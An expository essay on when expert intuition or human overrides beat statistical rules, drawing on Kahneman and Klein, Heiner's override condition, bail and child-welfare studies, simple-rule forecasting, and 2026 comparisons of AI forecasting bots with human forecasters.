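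Interviews about remembered infections cannot show how often nurses suspect an infection in a healthy infant, but experiments can test for both false alarms and missed infections. In *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk*, Gregg (2015) gave nurses case studies in which a patient might be developing an infection caught in hospital. Experienced nurses were more likely to identify the problem correctly once they had seen all the information. Time pressure seemed to make nurses worse at detecting that anything was wrong, so quick recognition did not fully offset the effect of being rushed.

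### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. He and Klein later spent several years trying to establish when professional intuition deserves trust, and to their surprise they mostly agreed.

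Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, for whom intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. For this to work, two conditions must hold:

- The environment must contain valid cues, which means that there are stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens next, or between those things and the results of possible actions.
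- The person must have had enough opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

The first condition does not require certainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but can still use information from the cards and the betting to improve their chances over time. Experience alone is not enough to meet the second condition. According to Larrick and Feiler, experts in many fields have needed about ten years or 10,000 hours to reach the highest levels, though some chess players became grandmasters in 3,000 hours. People stop improving if they spend those hours on the same easy cases.

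Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often suspected that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so with experience he grew more confident in a skill he did not have.

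Confidence cannot replace the two conditions, because a mistaken intuition feels much the same as a skilled one. Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, and weak evidence can fit together well if it all repeats the same point. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 percent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. An organisation deciding whether to trust an expert should therefore look at the task and at how the expert learned it.

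### Four occupations

Firefighting meets both conditions for ordinary fires. Burning buildings obey physical laws and usually show signs before they collapse. Commanders see many fires and learn quickly whether their orders worked. For example, if water is hitting the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds.

Kahneman and Klein regard medicine as an environment of fairly high validity. They do not discuss anaesthesia separately, but much of it fits their conditions well. An anaesthetist gives a drug and watches the patient's blood pressure and breathing respond within minutes, several times a day for years. The same anaesthetist's intuition deserves less trust when it concerns a reaction too rare for them to have seen or, if nobody reports back, how well a patient will be walking in six months.

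Picking stocks fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader gets plenty of practice and a clear result every day, but has almost nothing stable to learn. Some traders will still do well for years by chance and mistake this for skill.

Long-range political forecasting fails too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts of political and economic events for about fifteen years and found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on too many accidents, but the experts' failure alone does not prove this. Someone who forecasts events ten years ahead gets little feedback in a career, so experts might do no better than novices even if valid cues existed.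 Their intuition deserves little trust in either case.

The same contrast appears in a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who developed the index of expertise with David Weiss. He found evidence of skill in groups such as livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers. This partly reconciles Klein's findings with Meehl's, since Meehl's forecasters were mostly clinical psychologists.

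The two research traditions also hold experts to different standards. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare experts with their peers and with novices, while those in Meehl's compare them with the best available formula. An experienced clinician could easily do better than a novice and still do worse than a formula.

Shanteau's review, like the other evidence from occupations, compares jobs that differ in many ways besides cues and feedback. A direct test would vary the quality of the cues and the feedback separately, then measure whether people's intuition improved. Gregg's experiment instead varied risk factors and time pressure among nurses with different amounts of experience.

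### Expertise in part of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is normal in professional work. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and a financial analyst may know which companies will sell more products without knowing which shares are underpriced.

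One incident in the firefighting study shows how abruptly expertise can fail in an unfamiliar situation. A storage tank ruptured at an oil pumping station in midwinter, and the oil caught fire. Fire chiefs from six small towns had never seen anything like the wall of flame, more than 50 feet high. They could not recognise what to do and spent hours comparing options in groups. According to Klein and colleagues, the chiefs "stumbled around for two days" before taking a third day off to plan. The fire took a week to contain, largely with the help of outside consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what to do.

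### What the conditions mean for algorithms

A formula also needs valid cues, since more data won't help if none of it is related to the outcome. But a formula can use much weaker cues than a person can. Suppose that 6 percent of a bank's borrowers who have recently moved house default, compared with 4 percent of the rest. An officer who handles 100 borrowers of each kind in a year will see about six defaults among the recent movers and four among the rest, and in roughly one year in five the recent movers will, by chance, default less often. A bank with 50,000 borrowers of each kind will see about 3,000 defaults and 2,000, an unmistakable difference. The formula will then take that small difference in risk into account in every application.

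Kahneman and Klein think that formulas do much better than people where cues are weak. They note that studies in Meehl's tradition have not found clinicians missing a strong, obvious cue that a formula used. They think formulas should replace human judgment in personal lending, because few borrowers default and the warning signs are faint. Formulas also do better where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains at airports, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Between these extremes, a person with good feedback can learn most of what there is to learn.

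To build a formula, designers also need the right inputs, an outcome they can measure reliably, many similar cases, and reason to think that conditions won't soon change. The project must also be worth its cost. Before the researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses, designers would have lacked some of the inputs. Misleading feedback is as dangerous for a formula as for a person. If someone had fitted a formula to the typhoid doctor's records, it would have confirmed his predictions, because the patients he picked did fall ill.

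### What Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein write that their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed. These attitudes affected their advice. When an organisation introduced a formula and ran into resistance or unexpected problems, Kahneman usually saw obstacles to overcome, while Klein saw reasons to doubt the value of formal methods.

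Kahneman and Klein also had different people in mind when they thought about the limits of expertise. Klein focused on experts who do one job and sometimes meet a strange case, such as a doctor who realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. He considered spotting such anomalies a mark of real expertise. Kahneman was more concerned with professionals who take knowledge that works for one task and apply it to another. For example, a therapist who can tell how a patient will react in the next session might also predict how the patient will be living in five years.

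Both believed that most everyday intuitions are sound, but their hunches differed about how common the exceptions are. Their two conditions cannot settle this, because they describe where skill can develop but not how much professional work happens in such settings.

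## When does it pay to let a person override a rule?

Meehl thought formulas usually predict better than people, but he accepted that a person should sometimes override one. In an example he gave in the 1950s, a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict that he will probably go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, since a man with his leg in a cast will almost certainly stay at home. The formula has no input for broken legs, and its designers could hardly have included one, because very few people in their data would have had a broken leg.

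In his 1954 book, Meehl found that people who knew the individual did not usually beat the formulas. If every case were special, as some psychologists thought, they usually should have. Meehl quoted one of these psychologists, Gordon Allport, who called it a fallacy to conclude that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending because 80 percent of such delinquents reoffend.

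The cinema example is persuasive because anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and because nearly everyone with a broken leg stays at home. Most reasons for an override are weaker. An observer who is allowed to overrule the formula for anything unusual will also do so when the professor has a cold or a deadline, and the professor will often go to the cinema anyway. The baker's hospital stay falls in between. The loan officer can easily confirm it, but can't be sure that it makes the baker a better risk than other people who missed three payments.

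### Heiner's condition

A bank that lets its officers override the formula will get both good and bad overrides. The economist Ronald Heiner found a condition for when such freedom helps. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), he asked why people follow habits and rules of thumb instead of choosing the best action each time. He argued that people who cannot reliably tell when an unusual action is right may do better if they never take it.

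Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, derives the condition from five quantities. Applied to overrides, they are:

- *p*, the share of cases that are true exceptions, where departing from the rule gives a better result
- *r*, the chance that the person overrides the rule in a true exception
- *w*, the chance that the person overrides it in an ordinary case
- *g*, the gain from a right override, compared with following the rule
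- *l*, the loss from a wrong override, compared with following the rule

Averaged over all cases, right overrides gain *p*·*r*·*g* and wrong ones lose (1 − *p*)·*w*·*l*. Freedom to override pays if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by *p*·*w*·*g* gives:

*r*/*w* > (*l*/*g*) · (1 − *p*)/*p*

Suppose that 2 percent of the bank's applications are true exceptions and that a right override gains as much as a wrong one loses. Then *r*/*w* must exceed 0.98/0.02, or 49, for overrides to produce a net gain. In 1,000 applications there are 20 exceptions, and an officer who catches 80 percent of them makes 16 right overrides. The officer must therefore make fewer than 16 wrong ones among the 980 ordinary applications, an error rate below about 1.6 percent. An officer who mistakes one ordinary application in twenty for an exception will make 49 wrong overrides, about three times the number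 of right ones.

If a missed exception is ten times as bad as a wrong override, *r*/*w* only has to exceed 4.9. An officer who catches 80 percent of exceptions can then wrongly override up to about 16 percent of ordinary cases, as the table shows.

| True exceptions among all cases | Highest *w* if *g* = *l* | Highest *w* if *g* = 10*l* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 42% |
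| 10% | 8.9% | 89% |

Overrides can also lose money when most of them are right. If the bank earns $5,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $25,000 on one that fails, the officer's 16 right approvals earn $80,000, but four wrong ones lose $100,000. When a doctor orders a scan for a blood clot against a scoring rule's advice, a wrong override usually does less harm than a right one prevents.

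The condition holds exactly when the share of overrides that turn out to be right exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*), so an organisation does not have to estimate *p*, *r* and *w* separately. This threshold is one half if the gain and the loss are equal, and one in eleven if the gain is ten times the loss. The bank could measure the share by recording every override and whether it turned out to be right, as long as it eventually learns the outcome.

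The time people spend looking for exceptions also costs money. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applications are exceptions, and an officer catches 80 percent of them but wrongly overrides 1 percent of the ordinary cases. If each right override gains $1,000 and each wrong one loses $1,000, the officer gains $16,000 and loses $9,800. The net gain is $6.20 per application, which would pay for only a few minutes of reading.

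A bank can make the condition easier to meet by allowing overrides only for groups of applicants in which exceptions are common. If it allows them only for applicants with a documented serious illness, and 30 percent of those are true exceptions, then an officer who catches 80 percent of the exceptions can wrongly override up to 34 percent of the other cases in the group and still meet the condition. The bank then misses any exceptions outside that group. Heiner accepted this kind of loss because he thought people do better without some actions that would help them in rare conditions.

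### Petrov and the Vincennes

Arguments about overrides often rely on famous incidents. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Petrov later said he was never certain, but the alarm was false, caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

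Five years later, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly and showed it climbing, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The captain ordered his crew to fire, and all 290 people on the plane died. US Navy investigators later found that the system's recordings contradicted the crew's reports, and they thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

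The Vincennes shootdown was not strictly an override, because Aegis had not recommended holding fire. But in both incidents, people had a few minutes to decide whether to believe a machine, and they relied on how they expected an enemy to behave. Those expectations led Petrov to reject false data but led the Vincennes crew to misread accurate data. Skilled intuition requires learning from many similar cases with feedback, and neither Petrov nor the crew had learned about attacks that way.

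An organisation cannot use incidents like these to decide whether to allow overrides, because people remember an unrepresentative sample. An override becomes famous if the stakes were enormous and later evidence showed who was right. The officer who catches 16 exceptions and wrongly overrides 49 ordinary cases is right in about one override in four. If colleagues remember every rescued customer but only one in ten of the mistakes, they will recall 16 successes and about five failures, and will believe the officer is right about three times in four. An organisation that investigates only disasters may instead remember mainly the failures.

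For some overrides, nobody finds out whether the person or the rule was right. If an officer refuses a loan the formula would have granted, the bank never learns whether the customer would have repaid it. Much of the best field evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings and has the same problem.

### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on predicting whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Researchers can check this prediction only for defendants the judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that judges' decisions therefore determine which outcomes researchers can use to compare the judges with an algorithm.

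Suppose the algorithm would have released a man the judge jailed. Researchers could assume he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. But the judge may have jailed him because he threatened a witness in court, and then the assumption would make the algorithm look safer than it is.

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. This gives researchers a way around the problem. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, researchers can have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. They know whether the remaining 80 committed crimes, because the lenient judge released them all, and can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 committed crimes, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing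 whom to jail.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with a machine-learning algorithm, using random assignment among other methods. In a simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0 percent without increasing crime. It could do this while jailing a smaller percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics. The judges seemed to treat irrelevant information as informative.

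These figures are estimates of what would happen if courts followed the algorithm completely. The judges decided without seeing its predictions, so the study does not show how well they would have chosen when to override it. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, although Kleinberg and colleagues tried to allow for this in the study, which appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2018. The economist Ashesh Rambachan made a narrower claim, estimating that at least 20 percent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

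### When bail judges overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. The judges received a report with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. They also saw information that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

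A judge may override a recommendation because she would rather release more people, even if she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

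The researchers still had to estimate how the defendants whom judges detained would have behaved if released. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 70 percent and 12 percent of those misbehave, while another releases 90 percent and 14 percent misbehave. If misconduct keeps rising at the same rate, 15 percent would misbehave if everyone with a low score were released. The researchers made estimates of this kind for many cut-off scores, using the random assignment of cases to judges. The estimates depend partly on how they extend the trend, but they found similar results with several methods. Without random assignment, their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on what they assumed about the detained defendants.

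They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent of the average rate. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. In Heiner's terms, someone who overrides at random is as likely to do so in an ordinary case as in an exception, so *r*/*w* is 1. If right and wrong overrides matter equally, letting that person override the rule helps only when more than half of all cases are exceptions.

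The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To find out what set them apart, the researchers built a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from the information that the risk score used, much as Goldberg had modelled clinicians. The better judges were more accurate than the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that they made good use of facts the score left out. The weaker judges, like most of Goldberg's psychologists, were less accurate than the imitation.

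In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events, which is a form of occasion noise. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

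A ban on overrides would therefore have improved the average decision but lost what the best judges added. A court could instead let only judges with a good record override, but it would need many decisions from each judge, a way to estimate the missing outcomes, and agreement on what counts as a good decision. Agreement is easier for bail than for sentencing because the law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 with the same main findings.

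### Hiring managers and doctors

Studies in other occupations also suggest that frequent overrides are a bad sign. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied firms that hired low-skilled service workers using a job test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still choose a yellow applicant over a green one. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. If they had made these exceptions because of useful information that wasn't reflected in the test, their hires should have stayed longer than those of other managers.

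This comparison would be misleading if managers made more exceptions when they had harder jobs to fill or fewer good applicants. It also uses the average quality of each manager's hires, so a manager who often overrides the test could have made some very good exceptions along with many bad ones. To reduce bad overrides, a firm could ask these managers to record their reasons, then check which reasons went with better hires.

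The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues describe is mixed. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that differences in how patients would benefit did not justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and that many doctors did no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines about medication. Doctors have strong reason to choose well for themselves and their families, so their lower compliance may reflect knowledge of when a guideline does not apply. It may also reflect overconfidence, since the compliance rate does not show whether these patients did better.

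### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging field study looked at child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who received risk scores that a computer had miscalculated. These workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

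A technical fault sometimes gave the tool incorrect inputs, such as a count of zero past events when there had been some. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

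The workers took the tool into account when choosing which reports to investigate. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but among cases whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Workers also resisted some of the tool's errors. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers opened a case or provided services in more than half of the underestimated reports that they investigated,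 compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

By Heiner's standard, the workers were weak at choosing which mandatory labels to override. They overrode 43 percent of the mistaken labels and 34 percent of all labels, so they were only somewhat more likely to override a label when it was wrong. But overriding a correct label was not necessarily a mistake, because the score measures only some of the risks to a child, and workers also had to consider what the caller told them, any recent investigations and the agency's resources.

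The study is also limited because De-Arteaga and colleagues could not assign the errors at random, and many errors changed the score only slightly. Some scores also differed because information about the adults in a case changed after the first calculation, so a worker could have responded to newer information without noticing any mistake. The researchers did not test whether the workers would have done better than a tool that always worked correctly.

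Even so, the study helps explain why overrides can work in one place and fail in another. The hotline workers could still look up the original records, which contained the information the tool had missed, and they had made these decisions without the tool for years. A worker who saw a long history of abuse beside a low score had a reason to doubt the score, much like the observer who knew about the broken leg. The bail judges' scores were usually based on correct facts, so to improve on them the judges had to weigh those facts better than the algorithm did or know something relevant that it did not use.

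Organisations influence how often people override a rule by changing how much effort and blame an override brings. The county's workers needed approval to depart from a mandatory label. A recommendation can change what people do even when they need no approval to depart from it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. These results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences judges expect for themselves. For instance, a judge who follows a recommendation may expect less blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge's own gain and loss from an override can therefore differ from society's, and Heiner's condition may hold for one but not the other.

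### Algorithm aversion

People also reject algorithms for reasons unrelated to the case in front of them. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones, in one task about how well students would do on an MBA programme. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

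Seeing a model make mistakes is a good reason to trust it less if they are more frequent or serious than expected, but a poor reason to prefer a person who makes more of them. If the model is wrong about 20 students in 100 and the person about 30, switching to the person after the model's first few errors will lead to ten more errors per 100 students. An unusual fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, justifies overriding it in that case, but algorithm aversion can make people stop using it for ordinary cases too.

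De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasts of how people will behave, where even the best model must often be wrong. They link the aversion to people lacking control over an algorithm and not knowing how it works. In other experiments they cite, people would knowingly accept less accurate forecasts in return for some control, and having some control made them more willing to use an algorithm.

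This gives organisations a reason to allow small overrides even if the overrides themselves do slightly more harm than good. Suppose the bank's officers would ignore the formula if they had to follow it exactly, but would use it if they could adjust any score by up to 20 points. An officer could then raise the baker's score from 580 to 600 and approve her loan, but could not approve an applicant who scored 500. The bank would lose money on some of these adjustments, and it would still turn away a good borrower whose illness had lowered her score by 100 points. But it would be better off overall if those losses were smaller than the losses from officers ignoring the formula.

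## What changes when the odds are unknown or conditions shift?

Researchers have mostly tested formulas on cases that resembled the ones used to build them. When conditions change, formulas fail, sometimes badly. But people also predict poorly in unfamiliar conditions, and in several studies a rule even simpler than the formula did best. This weakens an argument people often make, that a bank should rely on its officers when it has no comparable cases, or when the economy has changed since it collected them, because a person can think about a situation nobody has met before.

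### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage described a decision with three lists: the possible states of the world, the available acts, and the consequence of each act in each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. These three acts and the egg's two possible states, good or rotten, give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelette to five wasted eggs. The cook can calculate the best act if given the chance that the egg is rotten and a value for each consequence.

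This is a small world because the lists leave out almost everything else that could happen, such as a guest arriving who can't eat eggs. Savage did not think people could plan their lives by listing every possibility, and wrote that they could not even plan a picnic that way.

A credit formula also works within a small world. Suppose it gives each bakery on a street a 4 percent chance of default, and the city then closes the street for two years to build a tram line. The formula has no input for roadworks, so its estimate will stay at 4 percent. The missing fact affects every bakery on the street, whereas in an ordinary broken-leg case it concerns one applicant.

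People can be good at recognising that a rule no longer applies without being good at predicting what will happen instead. A loan officer who walks past the barriers on the closed street will see that 4 percent is too low, but still has to decide whether the true figure is 10 percent or 50, and may never have seen a street close before.

### Why a simple rule can beat a complex one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that uncertainty often calls for simpler rules. He starts from the fact that a formula fitted to data depends on which cases happened to be in the sample.

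Suppose 4 percent of bakeries default across the city, but 6 percent do in the harbour district. The bank can use the city rate everywhere, or estimate a rate for each district from its own past loans there. The city rate is 2 points too low for the harbour, and this gap is its bias. The harbour estimate is right on average, but with only 50 past loans it has a standard deviation of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 50), or about 3.4 percentage points. The square of this figure is the variance, which adds to the squared bias in the same way as squared noise.

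If the bank has enough loans to know the city rate precisely, that rate has a mean squared error of 2² = 4, compared with about 11.3 for the separate estimate. The bank therefore does better with the city rate, even though it could know that this rate is wrong for the harbour. The separate estimate is better only when the bank has more than 141 harbour loans.

Running the same case twice can reveal an officer's noise, but it can't reveal this variance. A different sample of loans would have produced a different formula. Because the bank sees only one formula, and that formula always gives the same answer for the same case, the bank may not notice how heavily the answer depends on which loans happened to be in the sample.

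In a stable city, the bank can wait until it has 141 harbour loans. If default rates change every few years, older loans stop being relevant and the bank may never have enough recent ones. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) call the general idea the unstable-world principle in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, which Gigerenzer co-wrote. Under this principle, complex algorithms do well in well-defined games such as chess and in fairly stable tasks such as recognising faces, while simple rules do better where the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways.

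In a 1998 comparison by William Sherden, economists predicted stable quantities, such as government spending, better than simple rules did. The simple rules were more accurate for volatile quantities, such as interest rates, and the two were about equal for economic growth. If uncertainty favoured human experts, the economists should have had their advantage on the volatile quantities instead. However, economists also use models, so the comparison did not test judgment alone.

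### Equal portfolio weights

An investor with 25 assets can calculate the best mix from each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely it moves with each of the others. This mean-variance method requires 350 estimates: 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 figures for pairs of assets. With 50 assets it requires 1,325.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 models, including this method and versions designed to reduce its estimation errors, with putting the same amount into every asset. It tested them on seven datasets, judging them by later returns that were not used in the fitting. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal weights on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required. Errors in the estimates outweighed the gains from calculating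 the mix.

DeMiguel and colleagues used simulations that matched the US stock market to estimate how much data the mean-variance method would need to beat equal weights. It would need about 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. No investor has prices from a market that stayed the same for that long.

Some of the models may have beaten equal weights on some of the datasets, but an investor would have had to know in advance which ones. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the study in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal weights were still hard to beat. The original study compared fixed rules with one another, so its result does not support human stock-picking.

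### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated what percentage of doctor visits in the United States were for flu. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted a formula to data from 2003 to 2007. On data from the following year, the formula's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

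Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak in 2009. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, and the new version then overestimated doctor visits for flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more updates, Google shut the system down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that predicts this week's percentage by repeating the one in the latest CDC report, which covers the previous week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. These figures are based on the CDC's final data, which forecasters would not have had at the time. With the first published data, where available, the rule still did better, with an average error of 0.27 points compared with 0.42.

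The researchers suggest several reasons. Google had trained its formula on years in which flu peaked in winter, and swine flu spread in summer. News reports about flu also led healthy people to search for it. The one-number rule has no weights to fit, so its variance is zero, and each week's new count corrects it. But it can never predict a turning point, and it works only because doctors and officials keep counting patients.

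In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Jennifer Castle doubts that simplicity explains the one-number rule's success and argues that the researchers confuse simplicity with adaptability. One of their own results supports her. A rule that copied the figure from the same week a year earlier, which is just as simple but slow to adapt, had an average error of 0.73, almost twice Google's. A regression that they refitted every week did about as well as the one-number rule. In this case, recent data seems to have mattered more than a short formula.

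### When flexibility stops paying

People can adapt too, and a loan officer may hear about a change long before it appears in the bank's data. But Heiner thought that people become less reliable at choosing unusual actions as their surroundings become more volatile. If he was right, fewer of their overrides will do more good than harm just when overrides seem most needed.

Langlois illustrates this with a game in which a player earns 3 for an action that fits the current conditions and 0 for one that doesn't. A general-purpose action earns 2 in all conditions. If conditions never change, the player should repeat the one action that fits. If they change in ways the player can follow, the player should switch actions to match. But if the player chooses correctly less than two-thirds of the time, the general-purpose action earns more.

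A bank in a volatile economy might therefore stop trying to pick the industries that will do well, and instead offer everyone smaller loans and require more collateral. It would earn less than a bank that guessed right, but it wouldn't depend on a correct guess. Very stable and very volatile conditions can both favour a fixed rule, but a formula tuned to stable years would be a poor choice for volatile ones.

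### Predicting one-off events

Elections and wars are a harder test for rules, because each has features that no earlier case shared. Researchers can still score forecasts of such events in groups. If someone gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70 percent chance, about 70 of them should happen.

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes Tetlock's long-run study of 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Many forecasting questions had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock compared the experts with crude rules, such as always predicting no change or always extending the latest trend. The experts did not clearly beat these rules in any field, and formal statistical models did better still. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with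 one big theory.

Later research found more skill among people who practised on questions with clear answers and received scores. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the best of them, known as superforecasters, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Some people can therefore predict one-off events months in advance, but a person's job title is poor evidence of whether they can.

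### Automated forecasters in 2026

Until recently, only people could read about a new situation and estimate the chances of an unprecedented event. Developers now build forecasters from large language models, which can search the news for each question and give a probability with written reasons. Unlike a credit formula, such a system can use facts that nobody chose as inputs beforehand.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared teams of these bots with its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, where a score of zero means both did equally well. The figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

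| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer, the gap between ten Pros and the top ten bots was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the close result depended on limiting the team to the best bots.

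The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench, reported a similar result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would do on newer questions.

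In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. It objected that the 2024 superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. It also pointed out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. A system that copies market prices relies on other people's judgment and will repeat the market's mistakes.

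Good Judgment argued that people can do better, citing a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an automated forecaster only matched the market. Superforecasters gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100 percent chance beforehand, while the market gave it slightly more than 90. One correct forecast is weak evidence, because anyone who rounds 90 percent up to 100 will look better whenever the likely event happens. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, which has since almost disappeared.

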